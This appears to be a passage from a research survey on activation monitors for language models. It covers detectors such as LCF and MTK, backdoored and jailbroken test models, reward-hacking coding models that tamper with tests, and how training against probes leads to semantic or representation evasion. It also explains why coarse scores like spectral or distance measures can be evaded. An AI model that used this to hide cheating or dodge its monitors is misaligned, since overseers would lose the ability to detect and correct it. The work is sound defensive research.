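Trajectory scores measure how one token's activations change from layer to layer. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), which studies language rather than monitoring, defines some of the simplest. The path length is the sum of the distances between activations at consecutive layers, and the chord is the straight-line distance from the first layer to the last. The path length divided by the chord is 1 for a straight path and higher for an indirect one. For example, a path that goes 3 units in one direction and then 4 units at a right angle has a length of 7, a chord of 5 and a ratio of 1.4. Curvature measures how sharply the path turns, on average, from one step to the next.

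Computing these scores requires no reference data, but using them in a monitor still requires knowing which values are normal, and those may vary with the task. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) tracks similar quantities across the turns of a conversation and finds that one of its two signals behaves differently from task to task.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* describes a full anomaly detector, LCF, based on how activations change from one layer to the next. The idea is that a model normally refines its activations smoothly, while a hidden trigger or malicious instruction forces an abrupt change. LCF reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and calculates its score in five stages.

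1. For each layer ℓ, subtract the activation from the one at the next layer: **δ**ℓ = **h**ℓ₊₁ − **h**ℓ.
2. Compare this step with the same step in 200 clean examples. For each of its numbers, subtract the clean mean and divide by the clean standard deviation, then take the length of the resulting vector, *s*ℓ. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between the numbers.
3. Standardise each layer's distance, *z*ℓ = (*s*ℓ − average *s*ℓ) / (standard deviation of *s*ℓ), so that layers with large typical values don't dominate.
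4. Combine the layers into one score, *D*, which is the Mahalanobis distance of the list of *z* values from its clean average, with shrinkage.
5. Set the threshold. Leave out each clean example in turn, refit the last stage on the other 199 and score the one left out. The threshold is the value that 10% of these scores exceed.

Stage 2 ignores correlations, so 200 examples are enough. For Llama-3-8B, the monitor estimates only 4,096 means and 4,096 standard deviations per layer, instead of a full covariance matrix. Stage 4 does include correlations, but among only 32 numbers. It also counts deviations in both directions, so a layer whose step is unusually close to the clean average raises *D* just as an unusually large deviation does. The plain distance score would miss the first case because it passes anything near the centre.

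The main test used 56 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The researchers built them from four base models, seven kinds of trigger and two behaviours, insulting the user and refusing harmless requests. When LCF raises an alarm, it replaces the answer with a fixed message. Without it, the triggers worked nearly every time. With it, and with no attempt to evade it, the averages were:

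| | Attacks that still succeeded | The same, with no models excluded | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The paper's headline figures leave out two models, one based on Llama and one on the larger Qwen, on which about 77% of attacks succeeded. Both models misbehaved even without the trigger, so their "clean" activations looked much like the triggered ones. The paper excludes them because LCF assumes that a backdoor stays dormant on clean prompts. But the figures without exclusions are the better guide, because LCF is meant for developers who don't know whether a model is compromised and so couldn't exclude such cases.

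Combining all the layers improves detection on some models and weakens it on others. On one backdoored Llama model, 30% of attacks got past the full score, but only 0.5% got past a version that used a single layer near the end, because ordinary variation in the other layers obscured a strong signal in one. On the smaller Qwen model, the signal often lay in earlier layers, so the single-layer version missed 14.2% of attacks on average, compared with 0.9% for the full score. The full score is therefore safer for a developer who doesn't know which layers carry the signal.

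The false-positive rate is the more serious problem. The target was 10%, which is high for a public service, and the averages ranged from 12.5% to 15.7%. Most of these are close to the 15% of the weaker monitor in the earlier million-request example. The rate was above 10% for 53 of the 56 models, and in every test on jailbreaks and on instructions hidden in documents. The paper attributes the excess to chance variation in a sample of 200, but chance should produce rates below the target about as often as above it. Part of the cause may be that stages 2 and 3 still use all 200 examples when the monitor sets its threshold. Each example is then scored against a normal range it helped define, so it looks slightly more normal than a new prompt would.

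The researchers also applied LCF to models without backdoors. It flagged 92 to 100% of jailbreaks that used a well-known role-play template, and 62 to 100% of milder role-play prompts. Plain harmful requests were harder to detect. LCF flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, with false-positive rates of 13% and 22%. It seems to respond more to strange wording than to harmful meaning, at least in the smaller models. On Llama, its AUROC for plain harmful requests was 0.647. A detector trained on labelled examples reached 0.986, but it also needed dozens of extra model runs per prompt.

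LCF caught every text instruction hidden in emails and in questions about code. It also caught all the malicious code hidden in emails, where code looks out of place. When the surrounding document was about code, LCF's detection rate for malicious code on Llama fell to 43%.

These tests used clean emails and clean code questions for calibration, because general instructions did not work as a substitute. A company whose model handles email, programming and customer support would need a separate clean set for each and a way to choose between them. If it chose the wrong set, harmless requests could score as anomalous, as harmless Swahili conversations did under the Mahalanobis distance in MOOD.

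LCF also did little better than chance at predicting false answers, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models across 817 questions about common misconceptions. According to the paper, LCF detects displacement, where the list of layer scores moves away from its usual position, but not dispersion, where the scores spread out more around the same centre. On Llama, the scores for wrong answers were about 13% more spread out on average, but the effect was weaker on Qwen and absent on Gemma. Wider spread also increases the distance from the centre, but a difference this small leaves the distances for right and wrong answers almost completely overlapping. Timing may also matter, because LCF finishes before the model writes its first word and a mistake may only develop later.

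### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces distances with ranks. Its detector, MTK, compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 from nearest to farthest from the new prompt's last-token activation, then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, and at least 45.5 if 40 malicious prompts are nearer than any harmless one.

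The result is a list of ranks, one per layer. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, learns what these lists look like for harmless prompts. It repeatedly splits the data at random and flags cases that are isolated after only a few splits. MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks, but it is not a pure anomaly detector because its bank includes prompts labeled as malicious.

People usually make jailbreaks by wrapping a malicious request in text that persuades the model to comply. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect such a prompt to resemble malicious requests in some layers and harmless ones in others. On one Llama model, jailbreaks were closer to the malicious prompts in the middle layers and moved towards the harmless ones after about layer 22, so a monitor that read only a late layer could miss jailbreaks.

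Across ten kinds of jailbreak, MTK's average AUROC was between 0.923 and 0.953 on four models, and it beat seven rival detectors in 31 of 40 combinations of model and jailbreak. Its most distinctive result concerns harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a bomb-shaped cake. These make up a quarter of the harmless prompts in the bank, so the researchers also added such prompts to the rivals' training data for a fair comparison. The table shows three of the rivals. SelfDefend has a second language model judge the prompt, SmoothLLM alters the prompt slightly and checks whether the response changes, and HiddenDetect compares activations with a direction linked to refusals. The researchers set each detector's threshold to target a 5% flag rate on ordinary harmless prompts.

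| | Jailbreaks caught | Dangerous-sounding prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught, with such prompts added | Dangerous-sounding prompts flagged, with such prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | – | – | 95% | 2% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 55% | 99% | 26% |

MTK has the best combination, though it leads the unmodified SmoothLLM by only two percentage points. The dangerous-sounding prompts in the test came from the same public collection as those in the bank, so the rate could be higher for prompts written in a different style. The choice of reference prompts affects the AUROC, which ranged from 0.818 to 0.929 with other public collections in the bank.

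MTK's detection rate drops quickly as the threshold gets stricter. In a test on one kind of jailbreak, it caught 93% at a false-positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. HiddenDetect caught only 3% at 0.1%. In the million-request example, MTK at the 0.1% rate would catch 19 of the 100 harmful requests and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

### What each score keeps and discards

All these methods compress heavily. For Llama-3-8B, LCF and MTK each reduce 131,072 numbers per prompt to 32 and then to one. With four layers and 50 tokens, EigenTrack would reduce about 819,000 numbers to 22. What remains differs from score to score:

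| | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack's features | How unevenly activations spread over recent tokens | Which directions they spread in, and the order of tokens within a window |
| Fragmentation scores | How well the difference vectors for a subject agree | The direction they agree on |
| Length-to-chord ratio | How direct the path through the layers is | Where the path starts and ends, and its overall size |
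| LCF | How unusual the step at each layer is | The direction in which it is unusual |
| MTK | Whether harmless or malicious prompts are nearer at each layer | How near they are |

The information each score discards creates a blind spot. Because a spectrum ignores rotation, which a later section explains, activations could spread in entirely new directions without changing EigenTrack's features. LCF gives the same score to a rare dialect and a hidden trigger if both disturb the layers by the same amounts. MTK has the opposite weakness to a distance score, because a prompt unlike anything in the bank could still have harmless prompts as its nearest neighbours, however remote, and would then look normal. A Mahalanobis distance would probably flag that prompt, so pairing it with MTK could work better than pairing two distances computed on the same activations.

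Another limit of LCF and MTK is that they score only the end of the prompt, so they can detect a suspicious request but not an agent that starts cheating halfway through a long task. EigenTrack follows the model as it writes, but its tests covered only hallucinations and unfamiliar questions. None of these experiments tested misconduct that a model begins by itself in response to an ordinary request.

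## What counts as evasion

All the scores described so far miss some harmful cases even when nobody is trying to get past them. Evasion is a narrower kind of failure. It occurs when three conditions hold together:

- The harmful behaviour continues.
- The monitor's score for that behaviour moves out of the alarm range and into the normal range.
- The score moves because some process favoured low scores.

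The process can be a person who rewords a request until it gets past the monitor, or a training algorithm that adjusts a model's weights to avoid a penalty. A developer who penalises alarms, hoping to make a model honest, can therefore cause evasion by mistake. The behaviour "continues" if its effect stays the same, even when the wording changes, as when a coding model cheats in a new style.

Checking the condition about cause means asking whether the score would have fallen as far if low scores had brought no advantage. A developer can approximate the answer by repeating the same training without the monitor in the reward.

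### Blind spots, decay and improvement

Three other situations can leave a monitor just as quiet:

| | Harmful behaviour | Score | Did a process favour low scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Continues | Falls into the normal range | Yes, and this caused the fall |
| Blind spot | Continues | Was always normal | No |
| Decay | Continues | Changes, in either direction | No |
| Improvement | Stops | Falls because there is nothing to flag | Possibly |

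A blind spot is a kind of harm that the monitor never detected. For example, the guard model in the MOOD benchmark caught none of the insecure code, even though it was undisguised. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a probe on general examples of deception and tested it on coding answers, some of which cheated by tampering with the tests meant to check them. The probe flagged 51% of the cheating answers and about 10% of the others. The cheating answers came from models trained without any monitor, so the 49% it missed were a blind spot.

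If the same probe missed 80% of cheating answers after a model had trained against it, only the increase of 31 percentage points over the 49% baseline could count as evasion. A study that reports only the final miss rate doesn't show how much of it could be evasion.

Decay happens when a model changes for an unrelated reason and an old monitor no longer fits it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models to recognise four properties, including harmful requests and personal data, then froze the probes and updated the models in routine ways. After fine-tuning (further training on new examples), the probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of tests, depending on the method. After quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory), it fell that far in only about 2%.

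Nothing in these updates rewarded a low monitor score. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had moved rather than disappeared. Some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handled personal data, and the probes for personal data lost the most performance. "Unrelated" training therefore means training that did not use the monitor's score, even if it covered the same subject.

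Decay probably looks different in an anomaly detector. The idealised Mahalanobis monitor described earlier has 4,096 directions and a threshold near 4,307. If an update shifted every activation by 0.3 standard deviations in each direction, the average score would rise by 4,096 × 0.3², or about 369, to 4,465, and the monitor would flag roughly 95% of harmless text. The same shift would change the false-positive rate of a probe that reads just one of those directions from 1% to about 2% or 0.4%, depending on whether the activations moved towards or away from the probe's threshold.

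An outdated distance score is therefore more likely to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms than to stop flagging cases. However, an update that makes activations vary less could lower the distance. But if the distances of harmful cases fall after an update while those of harmless cases stay the same, random movement is an unlikely explanation.

A developer who penalises a high score hopes the model will improve rather than evade the monitor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports both outcomes, again with learned probes. When the researchers trained models against a fixed probe for harmfulness, the models evaded it. The penalty fell to zero, but a separate measure of harmful answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, harmful answers became much rarer. In a similar experiment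 on honesty, the score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Training rewarded low probe scores in both experiments, so the researchers could tell improvement from evasion only by measuring behaviour separately.

### Four sources of optimisation

Pressure to lower the monitor's scores can come from a user, someone who tampers with training, the training process itself, or the model while it runs. These sources differ in what they can change and how much information about the monitor they get.

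A user can change only the input, and in standard computer security vocabulary "evasion" refers only to this case. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines evasion attacks as changes to the inputs of a model already in use. It also classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker can do little more than send requests and look at the results, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. If the monitor uses an aggregate statistic, a gray-box attacker might know the formula, which is often public, but not the average, covariance matrix or threshold that the developer fitted. An adaptive test assumes white-box knowledge of the detector because it is meant to show the worst case.

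Someone can change the model by tampering with its training, which Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning. The backdoored models used to test LCF are an example, although their backdoors were not designed to keep LCF's score low. Tampering can also target monitors directly. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can teach a model to lower the recall of learned probes that were not used in its training.

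Neither of these security terms fits a training process that rewards low scores, since there is no attacker. The developer adds the monitor to the reward, and training strengthens whatever increases that reward. Training also gets far more feedback from the monitor than most users could. A user may learn only whether the service blocked a request, while a single run of the coding experiment by Wong and colleagues put about 100,000 answers through the monitor. Milder versions of the same pressure are easy to overlook. For example, a developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms has also selected for low scores, even if the monitor was never part of the reward.

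The last possibility is that a model adjusts its own activations while it runs, with no change to its weights. So far this ability looks very limited. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) found that three of ten open models could slightly shift a mix of internal readings, some of them trajectory statistics, but that none lowered its average score on learned safety probes. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable control.

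### Semantic and representation evasion

A monitor's score for a harmful answer can fall in two ways. In semantic evasion, the model switches to a kind of output that the monitor already misjudged. In representation evasion, the model changes how it encodes the same output.

Wong and colleagues separate the two by giving the same text to the original and trained models and applying the same monitor to both sets of activations. Representation drift is the trained model's score minus the original model's score. The test requires a saved copy of the original model and an unchanged monitor.

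Suppose a probe has a threshold of 0.50, and a text in which the original model misbehaves scores 0.90. After training, the model still misbehaves, but its new text scores 0.40. If the original model's activations on the new text also score 0.40, the encoding hasn't changed and the evasion is semantic. If they score 0.90, the new wording didn't lower the score, and the drift is 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50.

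The two effects can also occur together. Write *s*(model, text) for the score. The total change is then

[*s*(original, new text) − *s*(original, old text)] + [*s*(trained, new text) − *s*(original, new text)]

where the first bracket is the semantic change and the second is the drift.

| | Original model, old text | Original model, new text | Trained model, new text | Semantic change | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
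| Only the text changed | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Only the encoding changed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Both changed | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In the mixed case, neither change alone would have lowered the score from 0.90 to below the threshold. A developer who looked only for large drift might dismiss the −0.25 change as harmless, but without it the monitor would still have raised an alarm.

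The comparison must hold the whole context constant, including the earlier conversation. Baldelli and colleagues found that learned probes' scores for an unchanged sentence moved by tens of points on a 100-point scale over a long conversation, for reasons unrelated to control. If the original model read the sentence alone and the trained model read it after 20 earlier messages, the difference between their scores would mean very little.

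The test also needs adapting when the pressure comes from a user. A user doesn't change the weights, so the original and trained models are the same and the drift is zero by definition. The equivalent test scores the same harmful answer after a plain request and after the altered one. If the score is lower after the altered request, the model encodes the answer differently in that context.

Wong and colleagues used learned probes, but their method doesn't require them. A developer could measure drift in a Mahalanobis distance or a spectral entropy the same way, in the score's own units. A trajectory score may need closer inspection, because changes in different layers can cancel out in the total.

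The distinction between semantic evasion and representation evasion affects what a developer should do. Semantic evasion exploits a gap in what the monitor recognises, so examples of the new output can help close it. Representation evasion can leave the text as incriminating as before, so a reviewer who reads it might still notice the problem. Wong and colleagues consider representation evasion more worrying, because it may also break other tools that read activations, with no visible sign in the answers. In their runs it appeared only after semantic evasion had made cheating common, so a check at the end of training would not show which came first.

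### Hard cases

Suppose a coding model stops cheating and solves its tasks. The probe scores its new answers 0.10 on both the original and the trained model's activations, so the drift is zero. But a model that had found a style of cheating the probe never recognised could produce the same scores. The drift test shows how a score fell, but finding out whether the cheating stopped takes a separate check, such as running the code against tests the model can't alter. For honesty, the benchmark in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides such a check by comparing a model's answers under pressure with the beliefs it states elsewhere. Developers often want a monitor because no separate check exists for most of the model's work, and there they can't tell improvement from semantic evasion by the scores alone.

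Routine fine-tuning could also produce a drift of −0.50 on a harmful text by accident. The monitor would fail just as badly, but this would be decay rather than evasion, because nothing had favoured the low score. A matching training run without the monitor helps to separate the two. If its drift is also around −0.50, the monitor's penalty probably wasn't responsible. The location of the drift can also help. In the runs by Wong and colleagues, it was concentrated in the layer that the probe read and a nearby earlier one, which is hard to explain as an accident.

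Training can make a model more honest overall but harder to catch when it cheats. Suppose a model cheats on 60 out of 100 tasks, and the monitor catches 90% of those cases. After training, the model cheats on only 10 tasks, but the monitor catches just 10% of those cases.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with cheating | 60 | 10 |
| Caught | 54 | 1 |
| Missed | 6 | 9 |

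Cheating has fallen by 83% and alarms on real cheating by 98%, but the number of undetected cases has risen by half. Most of the fall in alarms is improvement, because the model cheats less. The drop in recall from 90% to 10% is evasion if the penalty caused it. Neither "improvement" nor "evasion" describes the model as a whole, so a developer has to report the rate of cheating and the recall separately.

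A monitor can weaken without the model evading it. Wong and colleagues describe one run in which the model never learned to cheat, so every alarm during training was false and the model had no harmful behaviour to conceal. Its activations still drifted by −0.2 on average, and the probe's recall on stored examples of cheating from other runs fell from 89% to 48%. If the model later started cheating, the probe would probably miss about half of the cases.

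In a few of the same researchers' runs, the model gave trivial or garbled answers that the monitor didn't flag, and they count this as evasion. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* counts garbled replies as a reduction in harm, though it lists them as a limitation. Its trained models gave such replies to many harmful requests and openly refused at most 1% of them. Under the definition used here, neither case is evasion, because the harmful behaviour has stopped. Little is lost when a model garbles its reply to a request for a weapon, but a garbled answer to a coding problem is a complete failure at the task. Developers therefore also need to measure performance on useful work, or they may mistake a ruined model for a safe one.

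### Does evasion require intention?

The definition does not require anyone to intend the result. Wong and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, that answered without writing any reasoning first. Each training step made answers with higher rewards slightly more likely, and over hundreds of steps this was enough to produce evasion, whether or not the model had anything like a plan.

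If the definition required intention, deliberate attacks by users and saboteurs would still count. It would exclude most evasion that results from a training penalty, and also the case of a user who keeps rewording a blocked request without knowing that a monitor exists. The monitor fails in the same way in each of these cases, and the same harm gets through.

Requiring intention would also raise the standard of proof. A low score, a persistent behaviour and a matching run without the monitor can together establish that a penalty caused the monitor's failure. Showing intention would take further evidence that the model had information about the monitor and used it to avoid detection. Representation drift can't show this, because blind trial and error can produce the same drift.

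Intention still matters for predicting what a model will do next. A model that is trying to stay hidden might look for a way around a replacement monitor, or behave well whenever it suspects a test. A model shaped only by a penalty has no such general aim, so a different monitor might work better. But evasion can carry over to new monitors without any evidence of a plan. When Wong and colleagues trained models against a language model that judged their written answers, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30 to 34%. These judges read text, so the result is only weak evidence about activation monitors.

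A developer who used "evasion" only for intentional cases might record the missed cheating as an ordinary accuracy problem and keep the penalty that caused the miss.

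## Does a coarse summary have to be evadable?

It is tempting to argue that an aggregate statistic must fail against a determined adversary, because a few numbers cannot describe a whole computation. The argument needs four premises. (Here a pattern means all the activations that a monitor reads for one case.)

1. A summary gives the same value to many different patterns.
2. Some patterns with a normal value also carry the harmful computation.
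3. Optimisation can find such patterns.
4. Finding and using them costs little.

If no pattern is both normal-looking and harmful, nobody can evade the monitor, however much information its score discards.

### Many patterns share each score

A monitor may turn Llama-3-8B's 131,072 numbers per token into a single score, which many different activation patterns can share. For example, if there were only two numbers and the score were *x*² + *y*², then (5, 0), (3, 4) and every other point on a circle of radius 5 would score 25. Fixing the score removes only one of the plane's two dimensions. In the same way, fixing one smooth score of 131,072 numbers leaves 131,071 dimensions free around almost every pattern. An exception is the exact centre of the normal region, which is the only point with a Mahalanobis distance of zero.

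A monitor that accepts every score below a threshold is even looser, because the accepted patterns can vary in all 131,072 dimensions. Adding more statistics barely reduces the number of free dimensions. For EigenTrack's window of 50 tokens and four layers, fixing all 50 singular values would leave 819,150 of the 819,200 dimensions free.

Spectral scores also have an exact symmetry: they stay the same when all the activations rotate together. Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 1), which form the rows of a matrix **H**. The entries of **HH**ᵀ are the products of each row with each row, here 9 and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The singular values are the square roots of this matrix's eigenvalues, √9 = 3 and √1 = 1. Now rotate both activations by 45 degrees, to about (2.12, 2.12) and (−0.71, 0.71). The products become

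2.12² + 2.12² ≈ 9, 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1 and 2.12 × (−0.71) + 2.12 × 0.71 = 0

The singular values are still 3 and 1, and the spectral entropy is still 0.33, although both activations point in new directions. This works for a matrix of any size. A rotation **R** satisfies **RR**ᵀ = **I**, so

(**HR**)(**HR**)ᵀ = **HRR**ᵀ**H**ᵀ = **HH**ᵀ

The symmetry alone does not let anyone evade a spectral monitor. If an adversary rotated the activations at one layer and changed nothing else, later layers would receive their inputs in the wrong directions, but someone who controls the weights can compensate for this. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models with 4-bit numbers, relies on a theorem that a rotation leaves the output unchanged if the weights are adjusted to compensate. *ARO* (2026) adds that the embeddings, all the layers and the output stage must share the same rotation, and *Independence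 Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the rotated model then gives identical outputs on every input. The theorem applies directly to models like Llama, whose normalisation only rescales. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models that also centre their activations need rewriting first, because centring singles out one direction.

But the rotation also preserves the spectrum of harmful cases, so a text that triggered a spectral monitor before still triggers it. The rotation would instead break a Mahalanobis distance or a probe fitted to the unrotated model, which would measure the wrong directions until someone refitted it.

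The figure of 131,071 overstates how freely the activations can vary, because each layer adds an update to the previous layer's activation, so the 32 layers can't vary independently. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated that real activations occupy only 1 to 3% of the available dimensions in six models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In a layer of 4,096 numbers, that would be about 41 to 123 dimensions, still far more than one score can determine. The first premise also holds for someone who can only write text. A score stored as a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token prompts, so some prompts must share a score.

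### Patterns that look normal and still work

Counting dimensions can't show that some activation pattern both looks normal to the monitor and produces the harm. The normal-looking patterns and the harmful ones can each fill a region with the full dimension of the space without the two regions ever touching, like the land on either side of a river.

The idealised Mahalanobis monitor with 20 directions has a threshold of about 38. Its score is the sum of squared distances from the average, measured in standard deviations, so an activation that passes can be at most √38, or about 6.2, standard deviations from the average in any of the 20 directions. If a harmful behaviour requires a shift of 7 standard deviations in one of them, the monitor always catches it, even though fixing the score leaves 19 of the 20 dimensions free. The version with 4,096 directions and a threshold near 4,307 gives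 a much weaker guarantee, because an activation could pass with a shift of 65 standard deviations in one direction if it stayed very close to the average in all the others.

Whether a real model could do anything harmful in such a state depends on what its later layers respond to. A pattern chosen only for its score would probably do nothing useful. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) examines steering, or adding a vector to a model's activations to change its answers. The part of the vector within the directions the output was sensitive to kept 93 to 104% of the effect, while the part at right angles to them had almost none. Random vectors within the sensitive directions also did much less than the real one, so a behaviour needs quite specific activations, and a normal distance or entropy does not guarantee that they are present.

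However, an adversary can start the search from a pattern that already produces the harm, rather than from a random normal-looking one, and change whatever the behaviour doesn't depend on. Activations can change a good deal without much effect on a model's output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues replaced one prompt's activation with a blend of two prompts' activations, in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the prompts were unrelated, the output typically stayed almost the same until the blend crossed a boundary, and then changed sharply. The change was sharper in larger models and after more training.

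The tolerance also depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, changed activations early in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the effect near the end. By one measure, the models were up to about 70 times more sensitive to some directions than to others. They also compared directions tied to a concept, such as gender, with mixtures of two such directions. Their fitted exponent is about 2.3, where 2 would mean that only the overall size of a change matters. At 2.3, an equal mixture must be about 5% larger than a change in one concept direction to have the same effect, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. This difference is small compared with the 70-fold range.

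So the overlap depends on whether the score responds to directions that the behaviour doesn't need. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give some reason to expect that the Mahalanobis distance does, because it gives heavy weight to low-variance directions. They fitted regression probes that predict a person's year of birth from Llama-2-7B's activations. Without a penalty on large weights, the probe relied on low-variance directions. Replacing one person's value along the probe's direction with another's did not make the model's predicted decade of birth follow, and the error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. A probe with a well-chosen penalty pointed in a direction with far more variance, and replacing the value along that direction cut the error to 7.1.

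If low-variance directions have just as little effect on harmful behaviour, a model could return its activations along them to normal without weakening the harm, which would also bring its distance score much closer to normal. This inference rests on learned probes for one attribute at one layer of one model. Variance is also a poor guide to what a model uses, since the better probe largely ignored the direction with the greatest variance.

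Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch in a learned probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that the probe weighted most and the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The two lists overlapped by about 12%. On held-out data, removing the shared features flipped 12% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 8.5%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features did affect behaviour, but in the main experiment removing them changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared features did.

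The overlap can also differ from one behaviour to another. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues at the company Alomana (2026) studied a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. One direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting. But the direction that detected questions about invented places and facts lay about 83 degrees from the one that made the model refuse to answer. A score that measured the formatting direction would be hard to evade, because returning the score to normal would undo the behaviour. The activation's total length, a cruder statistic, would barely change, because a vector only 0.6% as long as the activation was enough to switch the format. Galeone and colleagues caution that the angle between two directions doesn't predict how easily a behaviour can be steered.

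### One number that works, and a check that fails

Theory provides a clear example of each outcome. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse a game in which the attacker knows the defender's method. The attacker chooses a function, receives a random input as the trigger, and alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger but on almost no other input. The defender then sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

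If the functions are decision trees, the defender needs only one number, the depth of the leaf that the input reaches. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, using each bit's value to choose the next branch, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The leaf's depth is the number of bits checked.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the inputs are random bit strings. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, so it ends at one of these leaves less than 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). Let the trigger's leaf have depth *a* in the original tree and *b* in the altered one. Every input that matches the trigger on the bits checked along both paths ends at the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on all such inputs. These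 inputs make up at least 1 in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of all inputs, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40. The attacker can't choose the trigger, so *a* is almost always below 20 and *b* is almost always above 20. A defender who flags inputs that end at depth 20 or more catches over 99.9% of backdoors and flags under 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

A leaf's depth leaves out nearly everything about the computation, and the attacker knows the defender checks it. The check still works because a change this rare requires a deep leaf.

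A much more detailed check can fail for formulas made of AND and OR gates. Suppose a monitor looks at every gate and raises an alarm if any of them receives an unusual combination of inputs. Christiano and colleagues describe an example, found by Thomas Read, in which an altered formula differs from the original on a single input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the altered formula receives every combination at least one time in eight, so the trigger raises no alarm. The monitor could catch the trigger if the same function were written another way. With 31 input variables, one part of the rewritten formula switches on for only about one random input in a billion, and the trigger is one of those inputs.

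Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that for general circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even with a full description of the circuit and the input. The defender doesn't have to summarise anything, so coarseness doesn't explain this result. The attacker in the proof deliberately scrambles the circuit, using a construction that Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce. They find it much more plausible that training could obscure a model's workings in a looser sense.

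*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit for monitors outside the model. A prompt can hide harmful instructions in a puzzle that takes a long time to solve. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve it, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. The result doesn't directly cover activation monitors, which can read the model's state after it has solved the puzzle, but an aggregate statistic may still discard the part of the state that holds the solution.

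### Finding the overlap

Even if the overlap exists, an adversary who is a user can reach it only through prompts. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under practical assumptions, steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. They build on the finding in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. In their tests on three models, the prompts they tried did not come close to the steered activations either.

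A user therefore can't use all the free dimensions of the first premise. But to get a low score, a user only needs to produce some activation in the accepted region, not a particular one. Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, so the proof still leaves many candidates for a normal-looking prompt that scores low.

A model trying to control its own activations while it runs seems to have fewer means of doing so, since Baldelli and colleagues found only limited control. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence that later, more capable models can be worse at such control. That study tested simple concepts such as bread, which may be easier to control than deception, and it did not establish whether control has shifted to forms that its measurements missed.

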